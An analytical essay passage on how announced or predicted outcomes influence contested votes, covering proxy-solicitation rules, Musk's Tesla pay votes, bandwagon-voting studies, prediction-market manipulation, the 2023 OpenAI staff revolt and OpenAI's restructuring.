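The company first sets a record date, some weeks before the meeting. Whoever owns shares on that date can vote them, even if they have since sold them. Both sides then file their arguments with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and ask for votes through letters, advertisements and calls to large funds. Since 2022, each side's voting card in a contested board election has had to list all the candidates, so shareholders can pick some from each side.

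Shareholders can change their votes until the polls close at the meeting, because a later proxy replaces an earlier one. The votes come in over several weeks, and the company usually gets a running count from the firm that collects them for banks and brokers, but its opponents may not. In 2013 that firm, Broadridge, stopped giving counts to investors who wanted JPMorgan Chase to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive, but JPMorgan could still see them. A side that has the count can wait to publish it until it is ahead.

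### What Rule 14a-9 forbids

The SEC's Rule 14a-9 prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts in a proxy solicitation, and omissions that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. A note to the rule lists examples of what may mislead, such as predictions of future share prices. The last example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) is "Claims made prior to a meeting regarding the results of a solicitation."

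PocketLaw's *Section 240.14a-9 False or misleading statements* reproduces the note, which lists such claims as examples of what "may be misleading", depending on the "particular facts and circumstances". The note therefore does not ban them. An accurate count may be lawful even though publishing it could shift votes, an effect Simon's election forecaster had to allow for.

According to *Lying in Corporate Elections* (2024), an article by the law firm Sidley, several courts have held that early claims of victory can spoil a vote through a "bandwagon effect", in which shareholders back the likely winner because they think the result is a "foregone conclusion". Other courts have declined to step in. In one case, an activist investor announced several weeks before the meeting that it was clearly ahead with 80 percent of the shares voted, when only 66 percent had been. The court refused to issue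 a preliminary injunction, and the activist won.

Anyone who wants a court to stop such a claim has only a few weeks and must usually show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Judges in the federal court for the Southern District of New York have disagreed about irreparable harm in shareholder votes. In *Pantry Pride, Inc. v. Rooney* (1984), a supermarket company asked the court to block certification of the vote, but only if its opponents won. The judge told the company it could not "eat its cake and have it too", and found no irreparable harm because he could set the election aside later and order a new solicitation. In *Kaufman v. Cooper Companies, Inc* (1989), another judge found that breaches of the proxy rules would cause irreparable injury, though both sides had agreed on that point.

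These two disputes were mainly about other disclosures, such as a company's finances and a dissident group's plans. A new election is a reasonable remedy for a false statement of that kind, because shareholders can vote again with the correct facts. It works less well for a false claim of victory, because the side that made the claim would be in office by the second vote, and shareholders would have even more reason to expect it to win.

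The SEC's staff used to police proxy fights mainly by writing to whichever side had overstepped. Mondaq's *25 Tips for Receiving Fewer SEC Comments in Your Next Proxy Contest* told both sides to be "very confident" that the staff would review their materials. Sidley reports that such letters have become fewer and narrower, and that it knew of no recent enforcement action before a shareholder meeting. The firm, which takes the companies' side, mostly blames activists and thinks they escape the scrutiny that companies face, though the best-known early claim of victory in 2024 came from a company's own chief executive.

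### Musk's post on the eve of the vote

On January 15, 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent of the votes, and that otherwise he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla. He had about 13 percent at the time.

Two weeks later a Delaware judge canceled the stock options that Tesla had granted him in 2018. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) attributes her decision to concerns about Musk's influence over the board that had approved the options. They covered about 304 million shares, enough to raise his stake to around 20 percent, so the dispute over his pay was also about how much control he would have. Tesla's board asked shareholders to vote at the annual meeting on June 13 to ratify the award and move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. Krisher and Ivanova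 (2024), in *‘We’re starting a new book’*, put the award's value at about $45 billion on the day of the vote.

Both sides campaigned in public. On May 20, SOC Investment Group (2024) sent shareholders a letter urging them to reject the award and vote against two directors, James Murdoch and Elon Musk's brother Kimbal. SOC complained that Tesla lacked a full-time chief executive who was focused enough on the company. Elon Musk argued much of his case on X. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2024) includes one of his June 7 posts among the company's soliciting materials, which would make it hard to argue that his posts were outside the proxy rules.

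Late on June 12, Musk posted, "Both Tesla shareholder resolutions are currently passing by wide margins", and thanked shareholders for their support (InsideEVs). According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, he posted this a couple of hours before the remote voting deadline, and shareholders could still vote in person the next day. Reuters relayed the claim in a single sentence (Vijayaraghavan, 2024, *Musk says both Tesla shareholder resolutions passing by wide margins*). Bloomberg's *Tesla Jumps After Musk Says Shareholders Backed Pay Package* (2024) adds that he attached two charts and that Tesla's shares rose as much as 6.4 percent the next morning.

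The certified results in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2024) show that he was right.

| Proposal and test | Shares in favor | Shares against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay award, all votes cast | 1,761 million | 529 million | 77% |
| Pay award, without the Musk brothers' shares | 1,348 million | 529 million | 72% |
| Move to Texas, as a share of all outstanding stock | 2,001 million | 294 million | 63% |
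| Move to Texas, without the Musk brothers' shares | 1,588 million | 294 million | 84% |

Musk's post almost certainly reported an existing result rather than deciding the pay vote. Without the post, the award would have failed only if about 410 million of the shares voted in favor had instead been voted against it. That is nearly a third of the favorable votes from outside the Musk family. Large funds had probably decided by then, and Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Ratify Musk’s Option Grant* (2024) lists BlackRock and Vanguard among the supporters.

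The vote on the Texas proposal was closer than it looks, because the proposal needed a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. It passed by roughly 400 million shares, about as many as the Musk brothers held. Electrek had pointed out that low turnout would defeat the move even if the pay award passed. Musk announced a wide margin while people could still vote, which risked persuading some of his own supporters that they did not need to.

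The SEC took no public action over the post. Musk had described the count as current rather than final, and the margins were wide. Electrek noted that he left out the other resolutions on the ballot. Two nonbinding shareholder proposals also passed, one to shorten directors' terms and one on simple majority voting.

### The threat to leave, and the vote of November 2025

Musk's statement in January 2024 probably mattered more than his post in June, but it worked differently, as a threat about what he would do if he did not get the votes he wanted. He had somewhere else to build AI products, because he had founded xAI in 2023. A shareholder who thought the award excessive might support it to keep him working on AI at Tesla, whatever she expected other shareholders to do. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold would be 0.

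The certified results are weak evidence that some shareholders thought this way. Holders of about 711 million shares voted against Murdoch's reelection, compared with 529 million against the pay award. Some investors who were unhappy with the board's supervision of Musk evidently would not vote against Musk himself. They may have feared that he would leave, or thought that he had earned the money.

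Winning the vote did not get Musk his options back. On December 2, 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who had canceled them, refused to change her ruling. She held that Tesla could not reverse the result of a trial by holding a vote afterwards, and that the proxy statement for the vote contained material misstatements. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options on December 19, 2025, because it thought that canceling them was the wrong remedy and left Musk unpaid for six years of work. It did not base its decision on the shareholders' ratification.

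By then shareholders had approved a much larger award. It could give Musk about 424 million more shares, roughly 12 percent of the company, if Tesla met targets including a market value of $8.5 trillion. Robyn Denholm, who chaired the board, warned shareholders in a letter in October 2025 that Tesla might lose Musk as chief executive if they rejected the award. Musk said he did not want to build a "robot army" at Tesla if shareholders could then remove him. On November 6 shareholders approved the award with more than 75 percent of the vote. This total included Musk's own shares, so the comparable figure for 2024 is 77 percent, not the 72 percent that excludes them.

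### Disney and Trian

A similar claim appeared in April 2024, when Trian, an investment firm led by Nelson Peltz, was seeking two seats on Disney's board. On the evening before the shareholder meeting, several news organizations reported that Disney had enough votes to win, citing unnamed people who knew the count. Shareholders elected all of Disney's candidates the next day. Sidley probably had this contest in mind when it complained that early counts had leaked in "a recent high-profile proxy fight".

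An anonymous leak is harder to punish than a post under Musk's own name. Rule 14a-9 applies to people who solicit votes, and a newspaper that reports a count is not soliciting votes. The SEC would first have to find out who had talked to the reporters. The leak was accurate, and shareholders who saw it had only a night to change their votes, so there is little reason to think it changed the result.

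### Who has a reason to follow the winner?

Some professional investors have a reason to vote with the expected winner. A fund manager may want to stay on good terms with a company's executives, who grant meetings and may hire the manager to run the company's retirement plan. Suppose a victory for the dissidents would raise the value of a fund's holding by $10 million, and the manager thinks the fund's vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the result. Voting for the dissidents is then worth $100,000 to the fund on average. If a published count shows management far ahead and the manager lowers that estimate to one in ten thousand, the same vote is worth only $1,000, and even mild displeasure from management could outweigh it.

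Shareholders may also treat other investors' votes as evidence. Someone who has not studied the candidates might reasonably assume that large funds have, and copy their votes. But most small shareholders gain nothing by being on the winning side. The executives are unlikely to notice how they voted, and the result affects their shares the same way whichever side they chose. If they believe the matter is settled, the easiest response is not to vote.

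Many funds rely on proxy advisers, firms that study company ballots and sell voting recommendations. The largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. A recommendation gives clients a reason to vote one way, and because it is usually public, they can also infer how other clients are likely to vote. In a 2017 contest at Cypress Semiconductor, ISS first backed the company's candidates, then switched to the dissident's side after a court ordered the company to disclose more information. The dissident won, according to the law firm Hunton. The timing suggests that ISS's switch helped the dissident, but shareholders had also received the new information, which may have influenced their votes.

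Both advisory firms opposed Musk's awards at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, but shareholders approved them. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Musk wins 77% of Tesla shareholder votes for pay package* notes that advisers had called the 2018 package excessive.

### Experiments on bandwagon voting

Most research on whether voters follow the winner concerns political elections, where it is hard to separate a leader's popularity from the effect of being known to lead. *Rankings Matter Even When They Shouldn't* separates them by comparing candidates who barely came first in the opening round of French elections with candidates who barely came second. The two groups should be about equally popular, but the first-place candidates were 5.8 percentage points more likely to win the second round. Part of that gap arises because runners-up drop out more often. Among candidates who stayed in, coming first still raised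 the chance of winning by between 2.9 and 5.9 points.

Experiments also tend to find that polls help leaders. In Farjam's *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between political groups, and seeing polls raised votes for the most popular option by an average of 7 percent. In the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, people became more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining support. The experiment found no underdog effect.

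Before 2005, people in France's western overseas territories voted after television had announced the mainland result. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Turnout did not change significantly in parliamentary elections, where mainland results mattered less to local voters.

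Their evidence that people switched to the winner is much weaker. Before the reform, each extra point of the leader's margin on the mainland went with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories, and afterwards with about 4 points fewer. Merely lacking news from the mainland would give voters no reason to oppose its favorite so strongly. The second figure comes from only two presidential elections, in 2007 and 2012, so local opinion of those candidates could explain much of it.

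Brazil's 2018 presidential election produced the largest estimate. Faulty fingerprint readers caused delays, and some people were still voting after 7 p.m., when officials began to publish results. In the runoff, the vote share of the leader, Jair Bolsonaro, was 11.76 percentage points higher on voting machines still in use at that hour than on other machines, after adjustment for differences between them. Nobody knows how many people voted that late, but the gap is probably too large to be purely a bandwagon effect. An average machine served 323 registered voters, of whom about 255 would have voted, so about 30 people at each machine would have had to vote after 7 p.m. and switch to Bolsonaro.

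Other studies find little or no effect, or find that the main effect is lower turnout. Morton and colleagues cite research on the 1964 and 1968 American presidential elections, in which early results from the East barely affected voters in the West. They also cite a laboratory study in which later voters abstained more but did not follow the leader. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after foreign media published exit polls early. In the laboratory elections of *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), turnout on the majority side was significantly higher than theory predicted in 4 of 13 situations under one voting rule. The "Titanic effect", in which people on the losing side give up, was significant in 10 of the 13.

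Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments in six countries for *The Power of Polls?* because they thought the effect of polls on voting "remains uncertain". One difficulty is that a poll can influence voters yet hardly change the totals, if as many rally to the underdog as join the leader.

These studies suggest that news of who is ahead can shift a vote by a few points, partly by discouraging the losing side. A shift of that size could decide a proxy fight that stood at 51 to 49, but not Tesla's pay vote, in which 72 percent of the votes outside the Musk family were in favor. An honest claim of a wide margin is therefore unlikely to change who wins. In a close contest, claiming a wide margin could change the result, but the claim would be false and Rule 14a-9 would apply.

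### When shareholders sell instead of voting

Shareholders are easier to rush when they are deciding whether to sell. In the 1980s the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk argued that a takeover bid can pressure shareholders to sell even if most think the price is too low. Those who refuse may become minority owners of a company that the bidder controls, and their shares may then be worth less than the bid.

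Suppose a share is worth $100 to its owner if the company stays independent. A bidder offers $90 and will return the shares if the bid fails. If it succeeds, each share not sold to the bidder will be worth $75. An owner who accepts therefore gets $90 instead of $75 if the bid succeeds, and keeps her $100 share if it fails. If every owner reasons this way, they all sell shares they value at $100 for $90.

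If the bidder keeps whatever shares it receives even when it falls short of control, accepting becomes a gamble on what the others will do. An owner who sells gains $15 if the bid succeeds and loses $10 if it fails. She should therefore sell if she thinks the chance of success is above 40 percent, and a public claim that most owners have already accepted could be enough to persuade her. (Musk's 2025 bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit could not create this pressure, because only the board could accept it.)

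To fix this, Bebchuk proposed that each owner who offers her shares also mark whether she approves of the takeover. The bidder could take control only if owners of a majority of the shares approved. The owner in the example could then vote against the bid and still get $90 if the others outvoted her.

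## Did the predictions decide the OpenAI contest?

An OpenAI employee in November 2023 was in a similar position to the shareholder who sells for $90 what she values at $100. If most of her colleagues left for Microsoft, staying would mean owning shares in a company with almost nobody in it. She might therefore threaten to leave even if she would rather everyone stayed. This is a good reason to suspect that expectations decided the contest, but staff may instead have wanted Altman back, wanted the money from a coming sale of their shares, or turned against a board that would not explain itself.

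The explanations differ about who should have moved and when.

| Explanation | Who should have moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sincerely preferred Altman | His admirers, but not his critics | At once, whatever his chances |
| The share sale | Staff with the most shares to sell | As soon as the sale was in doubt |
| The board's silence | Staff with no strong view of Altman | Gradually, as the board ignored requests for reasons |
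| Expectations of his return | Anyone who wanted to be on the winning side | After forecasts of his return, and less once those forecasts failed |

### Support that came before the forecasts

Friday's resignations came before any public forecast that Altman would be back. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy reported in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* that there had already been "a flood of employee support" by the time he was discussing a return on Saturday, so the forecasts cannot have started the revolt. Many employees probably preferred him, including some the board might have hoped to win over. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, publicly told the directors to resign.

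Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied the case against Altman, changed sides because of what they expected to happen to OpenAI rather than a sincere preference for him. Neither has said that they came to trust him more. Their defections hurt the board the most.

### The $86 billion share sale

When Altman lost his job, OpenAI was weeks away from a tender offer, an arranged sale of employees' shares to investors. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's investment firm, was to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, was for sale. Divided among the roughly 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though former employees and other investors could sell too.

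Staff could soon see that this money was at risk. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put its purchase on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. In *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor report that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell all expected the sale to fail or fetch a lower price. After Altman's return, CNBC (2023) reported that the sale was on track at the original valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reports that the sale closed in February 2024, later than planned.

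The sale gave staff a strong reason to want the board to lose, but it gave each of them a weaker reason to sign the letter, because employees who had not signed could also sell their shares if the board gave way. One signature among 700 was very unlikely to change the outcome, so an employee who cared only about the money could have left the signing to others. Carrying out the threat would also have cost staff money, since investors would hardly have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation after the staff had gone to Microsoft, so if money was the main motive, the letter was at least partly a bluff.

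The effects of money and expectations are also hard to separate. Thrive's offer depended on Altman's return, so every forecast about his return was also a forecast about what the shares were worth. Separating them would require knowing whether employees with many shares signed earlier than recent hires with few, but no public record seems to match signatures to shareholdings.

### A board that gave no reasons

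The signers told the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also blames the board's haste. The directors correctly expected Altman to fight back with enormous resources, so they moved before he found out, but they had no plan for convincing the staff afterwards.

Toner has said that the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. That explains their secrecy before Friday but not their silence afterward. The complaint may have been hard to explain publicly. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. It is hard to describe a pattern in a short public statement without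 exposing the people who reported it.

A fuller explanation from the board would probably have kept some undecided employees on its side, but it might not have been enough, because Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons better than almost anyone and still changed sides. The silence also hurt the board because employees who distrusted Altman could not tell how many colleagues felt the same, and a detailed public statement would have given them something to rally around. Without one, nearly all the bandwagon signals came from Altman's supporters.

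### The betting odds while staff were signing

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events using cryptocurrency, had a contract that paid $1 if Altman was chief executive again by the end of 2023. Its price in cents was therefore a rough estimate of his chances in percent.

The price mostly followed the news. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that the odds flipped against Altman on Sunday, falling to 10 percent, when Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment. On Monday the price was as low as 18 cents by midday, then rose to around 50 in the afternoon. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) put it at 55 late that night, after Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations. CoinDesk didn't link the afternoon rise to any particular news, so traders may have been ahead of the press for a few hours.

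Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, provides a little more evidence. A chart described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) tracked the dismissal, the failed first attempt to bring Altman back and the successful second one, much as the news reported them. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, one user asked why the price was so high and whether there was news of a return. Another joked that losing a few small bets was a cheap way to find out who the OpenAI insiders were. These comments suggest that somebody may have traded on private information, but they are undated, so nobody can check them against events.

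A second market price is that of the token of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Altman founded. Fortune (2023) reported that the token fell from about $2.04 to $1.84 after his dismissal, rose to $2.54 on Sunday while the board was considering his return, and was at $2.29 on Monday morning after the board chose Shear. The price is a poor measure of Altman's chances, since it was higher on the morning after his apparent defeat than before his dismissal.

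The Polymarket prices cast some doubt on the idea that expectations of Altman's return were self-fulfilling. Traders gave him one chance in ten on Sunday night and less than one in five at Monday's low point. Yet more than 500 employees had signed the letter by Monday morning, when much of the press thought he already worked for Microsoft. Murati was more hopeful than the traders when she told Scott that the board was close to resigning, and other insiders may have been too. But she had heard directly from the directors how determined they were, while most employees had only the news of Shear's appointment.

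Employees could reasonably expect that morning that their colleagues would leave. Nadella's announcement made this believable just when Altman's chances of returning looked worst, because it gave everyone the same place to go. The prediction most able to fulfill itself was therefore probably that OpenAI would empty out. Altman returned because the directors found no other way to keep employees from leaving.

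### Could someone have moved the odds?

The Altman contract was small enough that anyone with a few million dollars of OpenAI stock could have afforded to make his victory look likelier. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reported that traders had bet just over $275,000 on it by early Wednesday, and the largest bet the article described had cost about $30,000. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, puts the final figures at $367,000 and 225 traders. Nothing suggests that anyone moved the price this way, or that employees were watching it.

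Later research suggests that betting to move a market's price might have worked for a while. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets at random in 817 Manifold markets, raising the price by five percentage points in some, lowering it by five in others and leaving the rest alone. They excluded markets where moving the price would have cost more than about $2. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

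Their markets had 27 traders on average, and prices were harder to move in markets with more traders or an independent estimate on another site. A push on the Altman contract's price would therefore probably have faded faster, but it would also have had less time to fade because the contest lasted five days.

Markets have since grown, but so have the bets that one person can place. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) notes that the betting exchange Kalshi said in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. The study simulated an election market with one very rich and biased trader, who could shift the price only temporarily. The shift was larger when the trader held more of the money in the market and when their estimate was further off. It was also larger, and lasted longer, when other traders copied the market price and were slow to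 learn. Traders betting on a boardroom fight might well do both, since few of them know anything that the price does not already reflect.

Fake trading seems to be a smaller problem. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) checked 600 Polymarket markets for traders dealing with themselves or swapping the same shares back and forth. The median share of suspicious trades was 0.97 percent, though it reached 22.2 percent in one market. The method misses schemes that involve several accounts.

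A bettor can also try to change the event instead of the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines five-minute Polymarket bets on whether Bitcoin will rise or fall. When one side had a 60 to 70 percent chance with a minute left, the less likely side normally won 31.8 percent of the time. It won 52.3 percent of the time when unusually heavy Bitcoin trading in the last minute pushed Bitcoin's price in its favor. Some of that trading was probably a reaction to news rather than an attempt to manipulate the bet. A contest for control can be even easier to influence, because an employee who has bet on the chief executive's return can sign the letter.

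### Applying the cutoff formula

The formula from the theory of bank runs helps to show what Microsoft's offer may have changed. Let θ be the share of its staff that the board could lose and still keep control. An employee who joins the revolt gains g if the board falls and loses l if it survives. The board then falls if θ is below

θ* = 1 − l/(g + l)

Suppose g is 7 and l is 3. Then θ* is 0.7, and the board falls unless it can survive losing 70 percent of its staff. Employees with a guaranteed job at Microsoft lose much less if the revolt fails. If the offer cuts l to 1, θ* rises to 0.875, so the board must be able to survive losing 87.5 percent. A board that could manage without 80 percent of its staff would have kept control before the offer and lost it afterwards.

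These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Nobody has measured g or l for any OpenAI employee, and both surely varied from person to person.

The result depends only on the ratio of g to l, so it would be the same if g were 0.7 and l were 0.1. Once hundreds of people have signed and another employer has promised everyone a job, one more signature carries very little risk, so even a weak reason is enough to sign. An employee might not want to let down a team leader, or might worry that Altman would remember who had not signed. The proceeds of the share sale do not belong in g, since employees would receive them whether or not they had signed.

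The formula leaves out public information, but OpenAI's employees had a very precise piece of it, the rising number of signatures on a letter. More than one outcome may therefore have been possible, and if so, people's expectations of each other mattered a great deal.

A staff revolt could not have defeated a board that was willing to lose every employee. Murati thought the directors were willing, and Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission suggests the same. Sutskever was not willing, however, and by late Tuesday the board had accepted a settlement under which he, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, so nobody found out how many employees would have left.

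### What a 95 percent signature rate can show

Toner gave her explanation of the revolt in a 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer transcribed in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said people inside the company heard early on that there were only two possible outcomes. Either Altman would return immediately with "no accountability" and a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. In her view, this got many employees to fall in line, whether they were thinking of the share sale, their jobs or their teams.

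As Toner points out, the outcome was neither of these, since D'Angelo kept his seat and lawyers investigated the dismissal. Her description needs some qualification, though, because the staff letter asked for new independent directors, a milder demand than a board of Altman's choosing, and Altman had proposed the resulting board in a text to Nadella.

If somebody spread the two-outcome story knowing it was false, it was a form of manufactured inevitability. It would have hidden a third possibility that some employees might have preferred, in which Shear ran the company and most people stayed. Murati, however, said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very likely have broken up if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Bloomberg.

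Each woman's account makes her own decisions look better, but the two are compatible. By Monday most employees expected their colleagues to leave, and a company in that state can break up even if most of its people would rather stay. This might still have been preventable on Friday, especially if Murati had publicly backed the dismissal. Her forecast that the company would break up may have been accurate by the time she acted on it, partly because of her own behavior.

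Toner also said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Once some of their colleagues called for his return, she said, people who had had terrible experiences with him found it very hard to object. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation, but he did not address the fear of retaliation.

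The economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification helps to judge that figure. People falsify their preferences when they misstate in public what they want, because of how others might react. Kuran used the idea to explain why Eastern Europe's communist governments looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989.

Two hypothetical companies have 770 employees each. In the first, 730 people want the chief executive back, and they all sign a letter saying so. In the second, only 300 do, but another 430 will sign once a third of their colleagues have. The first 300 signatures come to 39 percent of employees, so the other 430 sign too. Both letters end up with 730 names, or 95 percent of employees, but a secret ballot would have shown 95 percent support for the chief executive in the first company and 39 percent in the second.

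Taylor's figure shows that very few people were willing to be seen refusing, but not how many preferred Altman or would have moved to Microsoft. Early signatures are better evidence of both than late ones, because not signing was less conspicuous at first. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI*, a summary of the facts known that Monday, gives an early count of 505 out of 770, when any of the other 265 might have been asleep or on vacation. Once the count passed 750, only about 20 were left, and their colleagues could easily identify them. Some people who hesitated received pleading calls and messages. Even the early signers were under some pressure, because the posted list began with Murati, Lightcap and Kwon, three of the company's most senior managers.

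Fear of retaliation fits the late signers best. The first 500 or so signed when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, where he could punish only those who came with him. By the time the last few hundred signed, his return to OpenAI looked more likely. But they may simply have read the letter later in the day. The researchers who reportedly resigned on Friday did so without the protection of a large group, so it is hard to believe that they acted out of fear.

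Not everyone who had doubts about Altman falsified a preference by signing. Sutskever thought the choice was between Altman and the destruction of OpenAI, and he sincerely preferred Altman. A signature from someone in his position is evidence of what they thought would happen if they did not sign, but not of whether they trusted Altman.

The predictions probably didn't create the majority against the board, because too many people had taken sides before anyone made a prediction. But they may well have turned a large protest into a nearly unanimous one. That mattered because on Sunday the directors had held out against the employees' heart emojis, the investors and most of their own managers, and two days later they gave in.

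### The case for the staff

The revolt may still have been justified. A staff revolt can overturn a bad decision, just as a run can bring down a bank that deserved to fail. No shareholders could vote the directors out, so the employees were among the few people who could have stopped the board from making a serious mistake.

They had good reason to think it had made one. The directors gave Microsoft one minute's warning. They relied on a memo whose author had not checked Murati's accounts with the colleagues involved, and they appointed an interim chief executive who would not defend the decision. Mowshowitz, who shares many of the worries about AI that led to OpenAI's unusual structure, called the removal "massively botched". He wrote that the directors either had good reasons and needed to share them, or had no good reasons.

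Employees also knew more than outsiders about how the company worked. If it was about to fall apart, bringing back Altman under a changed board was a sensible compromise. The directors may even have gained something from it. Astral Codex Ten suggested that Altman might otherwise have taken full control of the board and ended the nonprofit's role, although it found the pessimistic view of the episode more convincing.

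The weakness of this defense is that the board's duty was to humanity in general, while many of the people overruling it were about to sell shares. They could judge how the directors had behaved, but not whether the complaints about Altman were true. Taylor later said the lawyers' review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That is consistent with Toner's explanation, which was about honesty. The staff had complained in November 2023 that nobody would show them written evidence. Toner and McCauley pointed out that OpenAI did not give employees the review's report either.

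## OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026: an announced outcome that was partly reversed

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of its business, the power the previous board had used to dismiss him. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only D'Angelo was still on the board. The new board and Altman agreed on the plan, so opponents had to try to stop it from outside the company.

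### The plan of December 2024

The press reported the plan in September 2024, and OpenAI (2024) set it out in a blog post on December 27. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it to fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

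OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise enough capital. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Five years later, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors now needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

OpenAI wrote that its board was still "evaluating" the structure, and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*, reported for Bloomberg only that the company was considering a change. But OpenAI wrote in its headline that its structure "must evolve", and it used "will" rather than "would" in the sentence about who would run the business. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, objected within a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he warned of "red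 flags", including that OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights.

### Money with a deadline

Investors had already made some of their funding conditional on the conversion. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not convert within two years. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead another round of up to $40 billion. It disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

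The plan and the deadline made the conversion look settled. Anyone who predicted that it would fail had to explain why OpenAI would give up $20 billion. Yet the same terms show that investors had doubts, because they bargained for a refund in case the conversion failed.

A deadline also puts pressure only on those who lose something when it passes. The directors risked losing their staff if they missed the deadlines that Altman set in November 2023. SoftBank's deadline put OpenAI itself at risk of losing funding, which gave more bargaining power to anyone who could delay the conversion and did not need the money.

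### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Before the rejection, Musk's lawyers had told the court hearing his lawsuit that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up the conversion, so he may never have expected to buy anything.

The bid was still awkward for OpenAI, because a charity may not hand over its assets for less than they are worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites January press reports that put the nonprofit's future stake at about $30 billion. That was 19 percent of the company at its October valuation, or 9 percent at the $340 billion then under discussion. Musk was offering more than three times as much. The two figures are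 not quite comparable, because he was bidding for control as well as a share of the profits. But OpenAI's plan also required the nonprofit to give up control, and his bid had now put a price on it.

The nonprofit ultimately got 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Some of the increase from $30 billion came from the company's growth to a value of $500 billion. A stake on the January terms would have grown to between $44 billion and $95 billion, depending on which valuation the $30 billion assumed. The larger percentage therefore added between $35 billion and $86 billion. How much of this Musk caused is unknown. Delaware's attorney general had her own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, and might have pressed for a larger stake anyway.

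Musk may also have changed what OpenAI's managers wanted. That February, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites the report because such rights often entrench founders. If the managers already had their own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge, they gave up less in their later concession than it seemed.

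### Letters, a petition and a court brief

Most of the organized opposition appeared in April 2025. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two days later, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. Later that month, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers signed Not For Private Gain's open letter, which urged California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit existed to keep commercial pressure from overwhelming the mission, so giving up control would violate that mission.

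Some opponents had commercial motives. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and another competitor, Meta, had asked California in December 2024 to block the conversion.

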